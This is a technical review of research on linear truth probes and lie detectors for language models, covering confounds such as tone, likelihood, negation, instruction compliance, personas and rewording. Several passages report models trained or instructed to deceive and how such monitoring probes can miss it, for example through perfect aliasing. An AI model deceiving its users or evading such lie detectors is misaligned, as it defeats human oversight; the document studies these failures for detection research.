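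A low baseline score is evidence against leakage only for the features the baseline used. Namjoo and colleagues warn that richer features might reveal more leakage, and that a classifier given only the answers can miss cues that depend on the question.

### What control tasks measure

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data, and researchers test for this with a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

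Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's about what the activations represent.

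A similar task for a truth probe could give each city a random label that applies to every sentence about it. High selectivity would not rule out tone, because a probe that reads only tone would do well on real labels that correlate with tone and badly on random ones. Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, while crossed designs and text-only baselines address confounds in the data.

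The method has critics even for its original purpose. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a control task simply memorises labels and guesses the most frequent one for any word it has not seen. The paper argues that such a task can be fairly trivial and unlike natural language.

A simpler precaution against memorisation is to keep all versions of a proposition together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a probe trained on "Canberra is definitely the capital of Australia" might classify the hedged version correctly in the test because it has memorised the proposition.

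### How to label a hedged sentence

A crossed design needs a label for "Sydney is perhaps the capital of Australia". There are three options:

| Sentence | By the embedded claim | By the whole sentence | With a third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is definitely the capital. | True | True | True |
| Canberra is perhaps the capital. | True | True | Neither |
| Sydney is definitely the capital. | False | False | False |
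| Sydney is perhaps the capital. | False | True | Neither |

The second column of labels takes "perhaps" to weaken the claim itself, which can make it true.

People who grade assistants often label each answer as a whole. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) count "I have no comment" as truthful, because it gives no false information, but not as informative. This rule is reasonable for grading, but in a probe's training data it puts evasive answers in the true class, and the probe could learn to score evasiveness as truth.

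Whole-sentence labels also unbalance a crossed design. With equal numbers of the four sentences in the table, hedging carries no information about truth until these labels are applied. Every hedged sentence then counts as true, along with half of the confident ones, and a classifier that only detects hedges gets an AUROC of 0.83. The accuracy of the probe in the worked example falls from 50% on balanced data to 25%, although its scores have not changed.

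A third class makes it even harder to tell whether a probe follows tone or truth. If every hedged sentence is labeled "neither", tone determines which sentences belong to that class, and the test can no longer compare true and false statements with the same hedge.

Labelling by the embedded claim keeps truth and tone independent, so it is the best choice for a test of tone. However, it counts a higher score for "Sydney is perhaps the capital" as a mistake, even if the probe is responding to the weaker claim. Examining the true statements separately avoids this problem, because they stay true when hedged. The fall from 0.95 to 0.45 in the worked example is therefore an effect of tone whether the label follows the embedded claim or the whole sentence.

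### Statements that are neither true nor false

Statements about which a model has no information fit better in a third class than under true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true and some were false. The rest used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and the researchers counted these as neither because no model could have learned anything about them.

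Three of the probes had learned only to separate true from false. To let them abstain, the researchers added conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled examples to work out which labels are plausible for a new statement. They counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label was plausible. These probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better, but the comparison favours them because their training data included such statements.

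The invented statements are worded as firmly as the others, so tone can't explain these errors. A confident score from a two-class probe may mean only that the probe had to classify the statement as true or false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe, sAwMIL, that uses every token in a statement and learns a separate direction for each class. They measured how much steering along a direction changed the probability of the correct ending compared with a random ending of the same length. Steering along sAwMIL's "true" direction had nearly three times the effect of steering along a difference-in-means direction. One of the two-class probes had nearly as large an effect as sAwMIL.

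They also found that sAwMIL's "true" and "false" directions are not opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. That conclusion may go too far, because each direction separates one class from the other two, so the "neither" statements affect both directions. If the centres of the three classes formed an equilateral triangle, the two directions would be 120 degrees apart instead of 180, even with true and false at opposite ends of a line. The finding is better evidence that "neither" statements lie off that line.

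Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how much the label for such statements matters, using the same models and subjects. They trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved the statements with invented names into the true class, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its classifications changed.

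| Statements moved into the true class | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Well-known fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random activations | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

For word meanings, about four fifths of the changes caused by invented names were from true to not true. Calling meaningless statements true led the probe to reject many it had previously accepted.

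Part of the 40.6% could be due to the number of statements moved, because the word dataset had about 3,500 statements with invented names and only about 2,500 true ones. But the dataset also had almost as many fictional statements as true ones, and moving the fictional ones changed only 8.2% of the verdicts. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. In their account, models have been trained on stories about Gotham City and represent claims about it separately from factual ones, while claims about invented places resemble ordinary facts.

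Neither study included any hedged statements, so these percentages don't measure how much it would matter how they are labeled. A researcher could measure this the same way, by training one probe with hedged falsehoods labeled true and another with them labeled false, then counting the plain statements on which the two probes disagree.

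## What do probes follow when truth and another property disagree?

Researchers have tested whether truth probes follow properties other than truth, including how likely a text is, whether it contains a negation, what a character believes and whether an answer obeys an instruction. Like the crossed design for tone, each test uses statements in which the other property no longer coincides with truth.

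### Text likelihood

Language models learn by predicting text, so their activations carry information about how probable a sentence is. True sentences are often more probable than false ones. A probe could therefore classify "The city of Paris is in France" as true only because "France" was easy to predict.

Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth and likelihood were correlated in their own data. Their main datasets use fixed templates about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. For each city, they wrote one true and one false statement, and they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. This kept a final word like "China" from revealing whether a statement was true, but it did not control for likelihood. The correlation between truth and log probability under the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2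 was 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for the Spanish words.

Adding "not" to a statement reverses the correlation between truth and likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish words. A probe that follows likelihood should therefore do well on plain statements and badly on negated ones.

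Marks and Tegmark also trained a likelihood probe on purpose. They had a LLaMA model write 10,000 passages that state no simple fact, such as the opening of a market report on sweaters. Each passage ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one. A probe trained to tell these endings apart classified the plain Spanish statements accurately but fell below chance on datasets where truth and likelihood are opposed. Adding negated statements about cities to a truth probe's training data helped it classify negated Spanish statements. They concluded that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

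That is good evidence against the likelihood explanation for probes trained on both plain and negated statements. It is weaker for probes trained only on plain statements, because truth and likelihood nearly coincide in their training data.

### Negation

Probes trained only on affirmative statements have trouble with negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann showed this for some early probes, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. On their account, a model represents truth along two directions. One holds for many kinds of statements, while the other depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

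The idea is easy to write down. As before, *y* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

*h* = *y* · *g* + *y* · *p* · *q* + noise

where *g* is the general direction and *q* the polarity-sensitive one. The product *y* · *p* is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for the false statement "Paris is not in France". In these examples, it records whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims about them.

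Among affirmative statements, *p* is always +1, so the difference in means points along *g* + *q*. Among negated ones it points along *g* − *q*. If a researcher trains a probe on affirmative statements and applies it to a negated one, the average score is

*y* · (*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = *y* · (|*g*|² − |*q*|²)

The probe still ranks negated statements correctly if *g* is longer than *q*, performs at chance if the two directions have equal length, and ranks the statements backwards if *q* is longer. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, *q* cancels out and the difference in means points along *g*.

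Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and used the general one to build a lie detector. Its reported accuracy on simple statements is 94% or 95%. For more realistic lies, the conference abstract gives 82%, while the online summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In reply to a reader of that summary, Bürger conceded that the general direction might be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every change in the data.

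The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0. Probes in the middle layers began to rank the negated statements correctly as well.

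The lengths of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7 the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction took over. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction picture as a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed feature of how models represent truth. (They used logistic regression, so the equation above is only a guide to their results.)

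Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for negated statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. They suggested that the early layers represent something like "close association" and that the model computes a more abstract property afterwards.

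A researcher who chose a layer by accuracy on held-out affirmative statements could easily pick layer 4, where the probe is nearly perfect but tracks something other than truth. No single depth is safe either, since Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in later layers for sums like "37 + 15 = 52" than for simple facts, and also later for statements that required counting over five or six cities. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the one they had found without the question.

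They probed only the last token and did not examine the models' answers. They acknowledge that their probes may have picked up other features that correlate with truth.

### Probes trained without labels

Labels are only as good as the people who write them, so some researchers have tried to find a truth direction without any. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced. It runs the model on a question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe converts the two activations into probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and the training procedure looks for the probe that minimises

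[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its opposite. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which rules out a probe that always gives 0.5. The hope was that few properties other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions meets these conditions. For example, a probe could set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for every other question. Both terms would be zero, so this animal detector would count as a perfect truth probe. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the method will find them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the result depends on which feature is most prominent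 in the activations, and they tested this.

In one experiment, each prompt contained a film review with a positive or negative verdict and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Three unsupervised methods, applied to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, classified the reviews with chance accuracy. Two of them sorted the prompts by the random word instead. One of these two, contrast-consistent search, did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

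A more realistic version replaced the random word with a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her view of the review, with that view randomly set to positive or negative. The unsupervised probes learned to predict Alice's view, largely regardless of the review. Another version described Alice's general position instead of stating an opinion each time. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned to predict her opinion on the topic that position concerned.

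In a model tuned to follow instructions, Alice's opinion dominated as clearly only when the prompt stated it more emphatically, with phrases like "I'm sure" and "It's clearly positive". This suggests that an emphatic tone can make an opinion more prominent in the activations. But the emphatic prompt also repeated the opinion several times, so repetition could explain the effect instead.

Labels protect a probe from this problem only if the other property is uncorrelated with them, as Alice's opinion was.

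### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the largest set of tests in which truth and other properties disagree. They wanted to know what happens when a model plays someone who believes false things. A conspiracy theorist who calls the Moon landing a fake is not lying by their own lights. von Klinski and colleagues nevertheless want a probe to flag the statement, because a user who reads it gets the same misinformation either way.

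They therefore measure truth against the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to say otherwise. To find this belief, they sampled five answers to each question. They kept only the questions where the assistant's answer matched the facts, so the default belief and the truth are the same for those questions.

Five of the 15 personas exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, such as a British wizard and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician and a phlogiston chemist. A short system prompt, for example "You are a staunch flat-earther," describes each persona but does not tell the model how to answer.

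von Klinski and colleagues put 1,486 questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as the matching persona, which gives 8,916 responses. A language model checked that the assistant's answer was right and that the persona's answer clearly contradicted it, and the first author then reviewed the questions by hand.

In these data, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues made a second version with both answers placed after the persona prompt. The probe then has to tell the assistant's true sentence about the Moon landing from the conspiracy theorist's false one when both appear to come from the conspiracy theorist.

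In the second version the true answer also goes against the persona's belief, against the role that the prompt assigned, and against what the model would probably have written. To separate these influences, von Klinski and colleagues built three confounder tests:

- **Likelihood.** The model reads the earlier rounds of a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, and nearly all the answers so far are wrong. In the next round, the wrong answer is far more likely than the right one. Its average log-likelihood was −0.001, compared with −4.383 for the right answer, so the model was almost certain to give it.
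- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her. One answer gives 42 and the other gives 13, in otherwise identical sentences.
- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer has the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer has the right ones, "[11]". Other items ask for round brackets, so the type of bracket gives no clue.

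*Do Truth Probes Read Truth or Tone?* runs eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, through all of these tests. All nine are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives the AUROC of each for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
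| Simple facts, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
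| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One question, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: facts and forced-opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes look fairly good when each answer follows its own prompt. Under the shared persona prompt, the probe that uses the follow-up question drops from 0.901 to 0.328, while the truth probe adapted to the chat format barely changes, from 0.899 to 0.885.

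That same probe scored 0.105 on the compliance test, meaning that in about nine out of ten pairs it ranked a wrong sum in the right brackets above a right sum in the wrong brackets. Seven of the other eight earlier probes also scored below chance. The eighth scored 0.956, but that hardly counts as a success because it ranked answers backwards on other tests, scoring 0.196 on the answers under their own prompts and 0.000 on persona belief.

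Likelihood can't fully explain these failures. The compliant answer is probably also the likelier one, since a model told to use square brackets will usually open with a bracket. But the chat-format probe and the probe that uses the follow-up question both scored 1.000 when likelihood and truth were opposed in the quiz. The quiz is an imperfect test, though, because its prompt prints the correct answer as a "factual assessment", and a probe could do well by checking whether the reply matches it.

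Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether probes fail simply because the model would not have written the text in that context. In this control experiment, they placed both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt, which made the false answer the one out of place. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better than under the shared persona prompt, and the one with the follow-up question rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Out-of-place text therefore isn't enough to cause the failures; it also matters whether the true answer or the false one is out of place.

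### Training on forced-opposite answers

The new probe is trained on the same kind of simple facts as the chat-format truth probe, plus examples in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The prompt might say to answer "No" to every question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. Von Klinski and colleagues include both "Yes" and "No" replies in the training data and label each by its factual correctness. In these added examples, the true answer goes against the instruction and is also unlikely, since the models gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability.

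For Llama, the new probe scored at least 0.976 on all five tests. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the perfect scores on the confounder tests are expected, because they designed the training data to separate truth from those properties. The persona result is more informative. Adding the forced-opposite examples raised the score under the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976, and a version without the extra subject of chemical elements did just as well.

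They take this as evidence that the confounds at least partly explain why earlier probes fail on personas. The comparison between probes gives that explanation less support, because the earlier probe with the lowest compliance score (0.032) had the highest score under the shared persona prompt (0.901). The new probe may also do well partly because its training included forced-opposite examples, which closely resemble the persona test. In both, a true answer follows a system prompt that calls for a false one.

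On Gemma 4, only four of the nine earlier probes fell below chance on compliance. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. The same training data can therefore produce a probe that is sensitive to compliance in one model but not in another.

The probe that uses the follow-up question scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests on Gemma 4, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Something other than the three tested properties must have lowered its score, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that more confounds probably remain. The new probe never scored below 0.900 on either Gemma model, but an earlier probe did better on Gemma 3 even under the shared persona prompt, scoring 0.934 to the new probe's 0.900.

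Fictional personas were the hardest. For Llama under the shared prompt, the new probe scored 1.000 on the conspiracy theorist but 0.892 on the British wizard. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 on the wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. Dies and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite in earlier work, that models represent fiction separately from fact. Both could be right, because Dies and colleagues tested statements without a persona.

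The study also covers only single exchanges, personas set up by a system prompt, and models of up to 70 billion parameters. In practice, a model is more likely to drift into a persona over a long conversation.

### Perfect aliasing

The chat-format truth probe shows how a compliance confound can get into training data unnoticed. In each of its training examples, the user asks the model to state a fact. A true statement complies with the request and a false one does not, so the labels for truth and for compliance are identical. (This can't be the only cause of its failure, because the plain-text version, which involves no request, did even worse.)

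*The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this situation, in which two properties have the same label on every training example, "perfect aliasing". It studies a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies receives the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer.

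With a rival, the truth and prescribed-answer labels are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for one has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the other. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low truth score does not by itself show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

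Training on both ally and rival conversations fixes this, because the true bit and the prescribed answer then differ in half of the data. A probe trained this way on the same model scored 1.000 on the same rival conversations, so the true bit could still be read from the model's representations. This probe can't be the old one with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would get the ally conversations wrong. It also can't work by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role, because no weighted sum of the two gives the true bit in all four cases.

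Aliasing makes either outcome possible but does not determine which one occurs. In two models that had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In a Llama model instructed to deceive, two probes differed only in the wording of the system prompt in their training data. One scored 0.080 on rivals and the other 0.986, but both were perfect on allies, so a researcher could not have used the ally conversations to tell which probe to trust.

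The remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The most important limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe could be reading a retained copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. In that version, none of the models trained with rewards learned to deceive only rivals.

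Negated statements, forced-opposite answers and conversations with rivals all add cases to a training set in which truth and the rival property disagree. For tone, the corresponding cases are hedged true statements and confidently worded false ones.

### How these results bear on tone

Likelihood and compliance are related to tone but distinct from it. In the compliance test, both answers are bare numbers in brackets, and in the persona-belief test, both use the same sentence. The quiz answers are "Yes" or "No". Since the answers within each test are equally firm, tone can't have caused the failures, and a probe that passes all three tests could still follow tone. The persona answers don't test for this either, because the instructions for checking them excluded hedged answers.

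The results show that a truth probe can score well on ordinary data and still follow another property when that property disagrees with truth. They also show that the cause is often in the training data, where a researcher can fix it. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a probe follows tone if tone correlates with truth in its training data. The results don't measure how large the effect of tone is, and a given probe may show none.

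Tone can also affect a probe's score indirectly. A hedge or a booster changes a sentence's likelihood under the model, so a probe that follows likelihood may react to both if the model rarely uses either. If the prompt asks for a direct answer, a hedged reply is less compliant, so a probe that follows compliance may give it a lower score. A test of tone should therefore record the likelihood of each version and avoid prompts that favour one style.

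Forced-opposite training does not stop a probe from responding to tone, because its examples are all plain statements and one-word answers. In the earlier illustration, an activation was *y* · *t* + *s* · *c* plus noise, with *t* for truth and *c* for confident tone. If *s* is the same throughout the training data, tone cancels out of the difference in means, and the probe points along *t*. Changing a hedged statement into a confident one then changes its score by 2(*t* · *c*). Unless *t* and *c* are at right angles, the score changes with tone, even though tone and truth were not correlated in the training data.

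## Does a probe's verdict survive a change of wording or of task?

A probe that reads truth should classify "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "Toronto is a Canadian city" the same way. If it gets the reworded sentence wrong, the model may represent that sentence's truth along a different direction, which the probe misses. Or the model may represent it only weakly, in which case no probe will do well.

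Retraining the probe on the new wording separates these explanations. To see why, suppose that truth adds *y* · *t* to the activation under the old wording and *y* · *u* under the new one, where *y* is again +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose also that the noise is normal, with a variance of 1 in every direction. A probe that points along *t* then has an AUROC on the new wording of

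Φ(√2 · |*u*| · cos *α*)

Here *α* is the angle between *t* and *u*, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A probe retrained on the new wording points along *u*, so its angle is zero. If the truth signal has a length of 1 under the old wording, the results are:

| Effect of the rewording | AUROC of old probe | AUROC of retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
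| Direction turns by 60 degrees | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Direction turns by 90 degrees | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Signal shrinks to a quarter | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The old probe does worse in all of the last three cases, but the retrained probe does worse only when the signal itself shrinks.

### Retraining on reworded statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used this method on ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took simple true and false statements from one dataset, and questions paired with right and wrong answers from three others, including TruthfulQA. They then added typos or stray punctuation to the text, machine-translated it into French and Spanish, negated it, or reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained and tested a new probe on each altered version.

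Haller and colleagues put these changes on one scale using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens, so a text whose tokens each got a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Text unlike the training data should have a high perplexity. They checked this with an OLMo model, whose training data is public, and found that versions of the simple statements with higher perplexity shared fewer six-token sequences with that data, with a correlation of −0.69.

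For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on the original simple statements was at least 0.96, both for probes and for asking the model directly whether a statement was correct. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.64 for asking the model. A small neural network did about as badly as the linear probe, so the drop was not merely due to the information taking a nonlinear form.

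The slopes are useful mainly for comparison. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1, and some of theirs do. With the neural network probe, Llama 3.1 70B had a slope of −1.53 on the simple statements, while Gemma-3 4B had a slope of only −0.07, so the problem varies widely across models.

The type of rewording mattered too. Typos, punctuation changes and inverted word order lowered the AUROC roughly in line with the change in perplexity. Translation lowered it more, although it barely changed perplexity. Negation had no effect on the retrained probes. This suggests that when a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, the model still represents truth but along a different direction, as Bürger and colleagues proposed.

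Because the probes were retrained, the other declines are evidence about the model's representations, not just one probe's direction. But they don't show that the representation of truth is what failed. A typo in "Toronto" may keep the model from identifying the city, in which case it has no truth value to represent. Haller and colleagues found about as steep a decline when they repeated the analysis using only questions the model had answered correctly. But the model had answered those questions in their original wording, so this doesn't show that it could interpret the altered versions.

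They also chose the layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable at different layers for different kinds of statements, so some of the missing signal might be in another layer.

None of the alterations was meant to make a statement sound more or less certain. Haller and colleagues wanted to use more natural rewordings, but found it hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unusual enough.

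### Testing the old probe on new wording

A probe in use has to work on new wording without being retrained. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* as part of a study of 11 models. (They use "confidence" to mean the model's internal representation of whether an answer is correct.) They first looked for the few directions in activation space that vary most closely with the labels for right and wrong answers. These directions form what they call the discriminative subspace, which worked best in their models with two to eight dimensions.

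The paraphrase test used Qwen2-7B and a right and a wrong answer to each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Each answer appeared in five versions: the original, and one each beginning with "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," and "Simply put,". Within the discriminative subspace, the variance was 243 among versions of the same answer and 4,224 between answers, so paraphrase style accounted for 5.4% of the total variance there.

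Cho and colleagues then trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on paraphrased answers to questions it had not seen. It reached an AUROC of 0.926, within the range of about 0.91 to 0.94 that their probes for this model scored on unparaphrased answers to unseen questions. The new openings therefore lowered the score little or not at all. Cho and colleagues describe the result as a 7.2% decline because they compare it with the probe's score of 0.998 on its own training data.

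This is good evidence that a probe can be unaffected by a neutral opening phrase, but weak evidence about tone. "To be precise, Canberra" is hardly more confident than "Canberra", and none of the openings is a hedge. The templates also leave the answer itself unchanged, so adding "Simply put," doesn't remove the surface cues in TruthfulQA's answers, such as opening negations. A probe that relied on those cues would also pass this test.

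In a third study, a probe appears to fail completely when the questions are reworded. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. A probe trained to tell the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction the probe found is tied to the questions' surface wording.

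Other results in the study make that conclusion doubtful. The same direction worked almost perfectly in four of the five models on MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. A direction tied to the wording of TruthfulQA would be unlikely to work on exam questions about chemistry but fail on a light paraphrase of TruthfulQA. The amount of rewording also made little difference. For the Llama model, the AUROC was 0.587 after swapping words, 0.593 after restructuring the sentences and 0.579 after translating the questions into another language and back.

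A difference between the fine-tuned models could explain both oddities. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell the two models in a pair apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more from the first layer. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a trace in the activations, and the "honesty" probe may partly detect that trace. The paraphrase test may have used models fine-tuned with different settings, because Zolfaghari had lost access to the original computing environment. If so, a probe that relied on traces in the original pair would fail on the new pair, whatever the wording of the questions.

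Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty direction because the two are nearly at right angles. But the control measured the fingerprint in a different pair of models, and each pair may have its own. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about building truth probes from two fine-tuned models than as a warning about paraphrase.

### From one task to another

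A change of task alters the wording, the topic and the kind of reasoning at once, but some probes still perform surprisingly well. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on plain and negated statements about cities and tested it on negated statements about Spanish words. Its accuracy was 0.96 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.99 for LLaMA-2-70B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a text-only baseline on the same statements, and it scored 0.50, so shared wording can't explain the probe's accuracy.

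The results of the same comparison are much worse for statements about numbers. When the training statements said that one number was larger than another and the test statements said "smaller", the text-only baseline got every answer wrong. This makes sense, since the pairs of numbers that make "larger than" true make "smaller than" false. The probe's accuracy was 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

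Two studies from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether probes transfer in general. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They used another model to judge whether each answer was right, and trained a probe for each dataset. Probes for the general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's data, but most others transferred poorly. Probes with more similar directions transferred better to each other's datasets (correlation 0.59).

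Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple factual statements and found that the probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on questions and answers, and on summaries of news articles. Results on negated statements depended on the model. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, those on Llama-3.1-8B worked on four, and those on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct worked on all six. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

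Cho and colleagues also tested transfer, and their results fall in between. The designs differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Azizian and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model's own answers | Simple statements from a dataset | Right and wrong answers from a dataset |
| Test text | The model's own answers to another task | Mostly text from datasets, plus the model's own trivia answers | Answers from another dataset |
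| Standard for good transfer | A probe trained on the target task | An AUROC above 0.5 | Chance, and a probe trained on the target dataset |
| Result | Good between similar tasks only | Above chance on most tests | 0.39–0.66 after training on one dataset, 0.73–0.91 after training on three |

The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of success. If a probe scored 0.70 on a new task and a probe trained for that task scored 0.85, Bao and colleagues would call the result generalization, while Azizian and colleagues would call it a failure. The choice of tasks also matters. Both studies found that probes transfer between tasks that rely on recalling facts. But Azizian and colleagues' most isolated tasks included maths problems that the model had to solve itself, and Bao and colleagues tested nothing similar.

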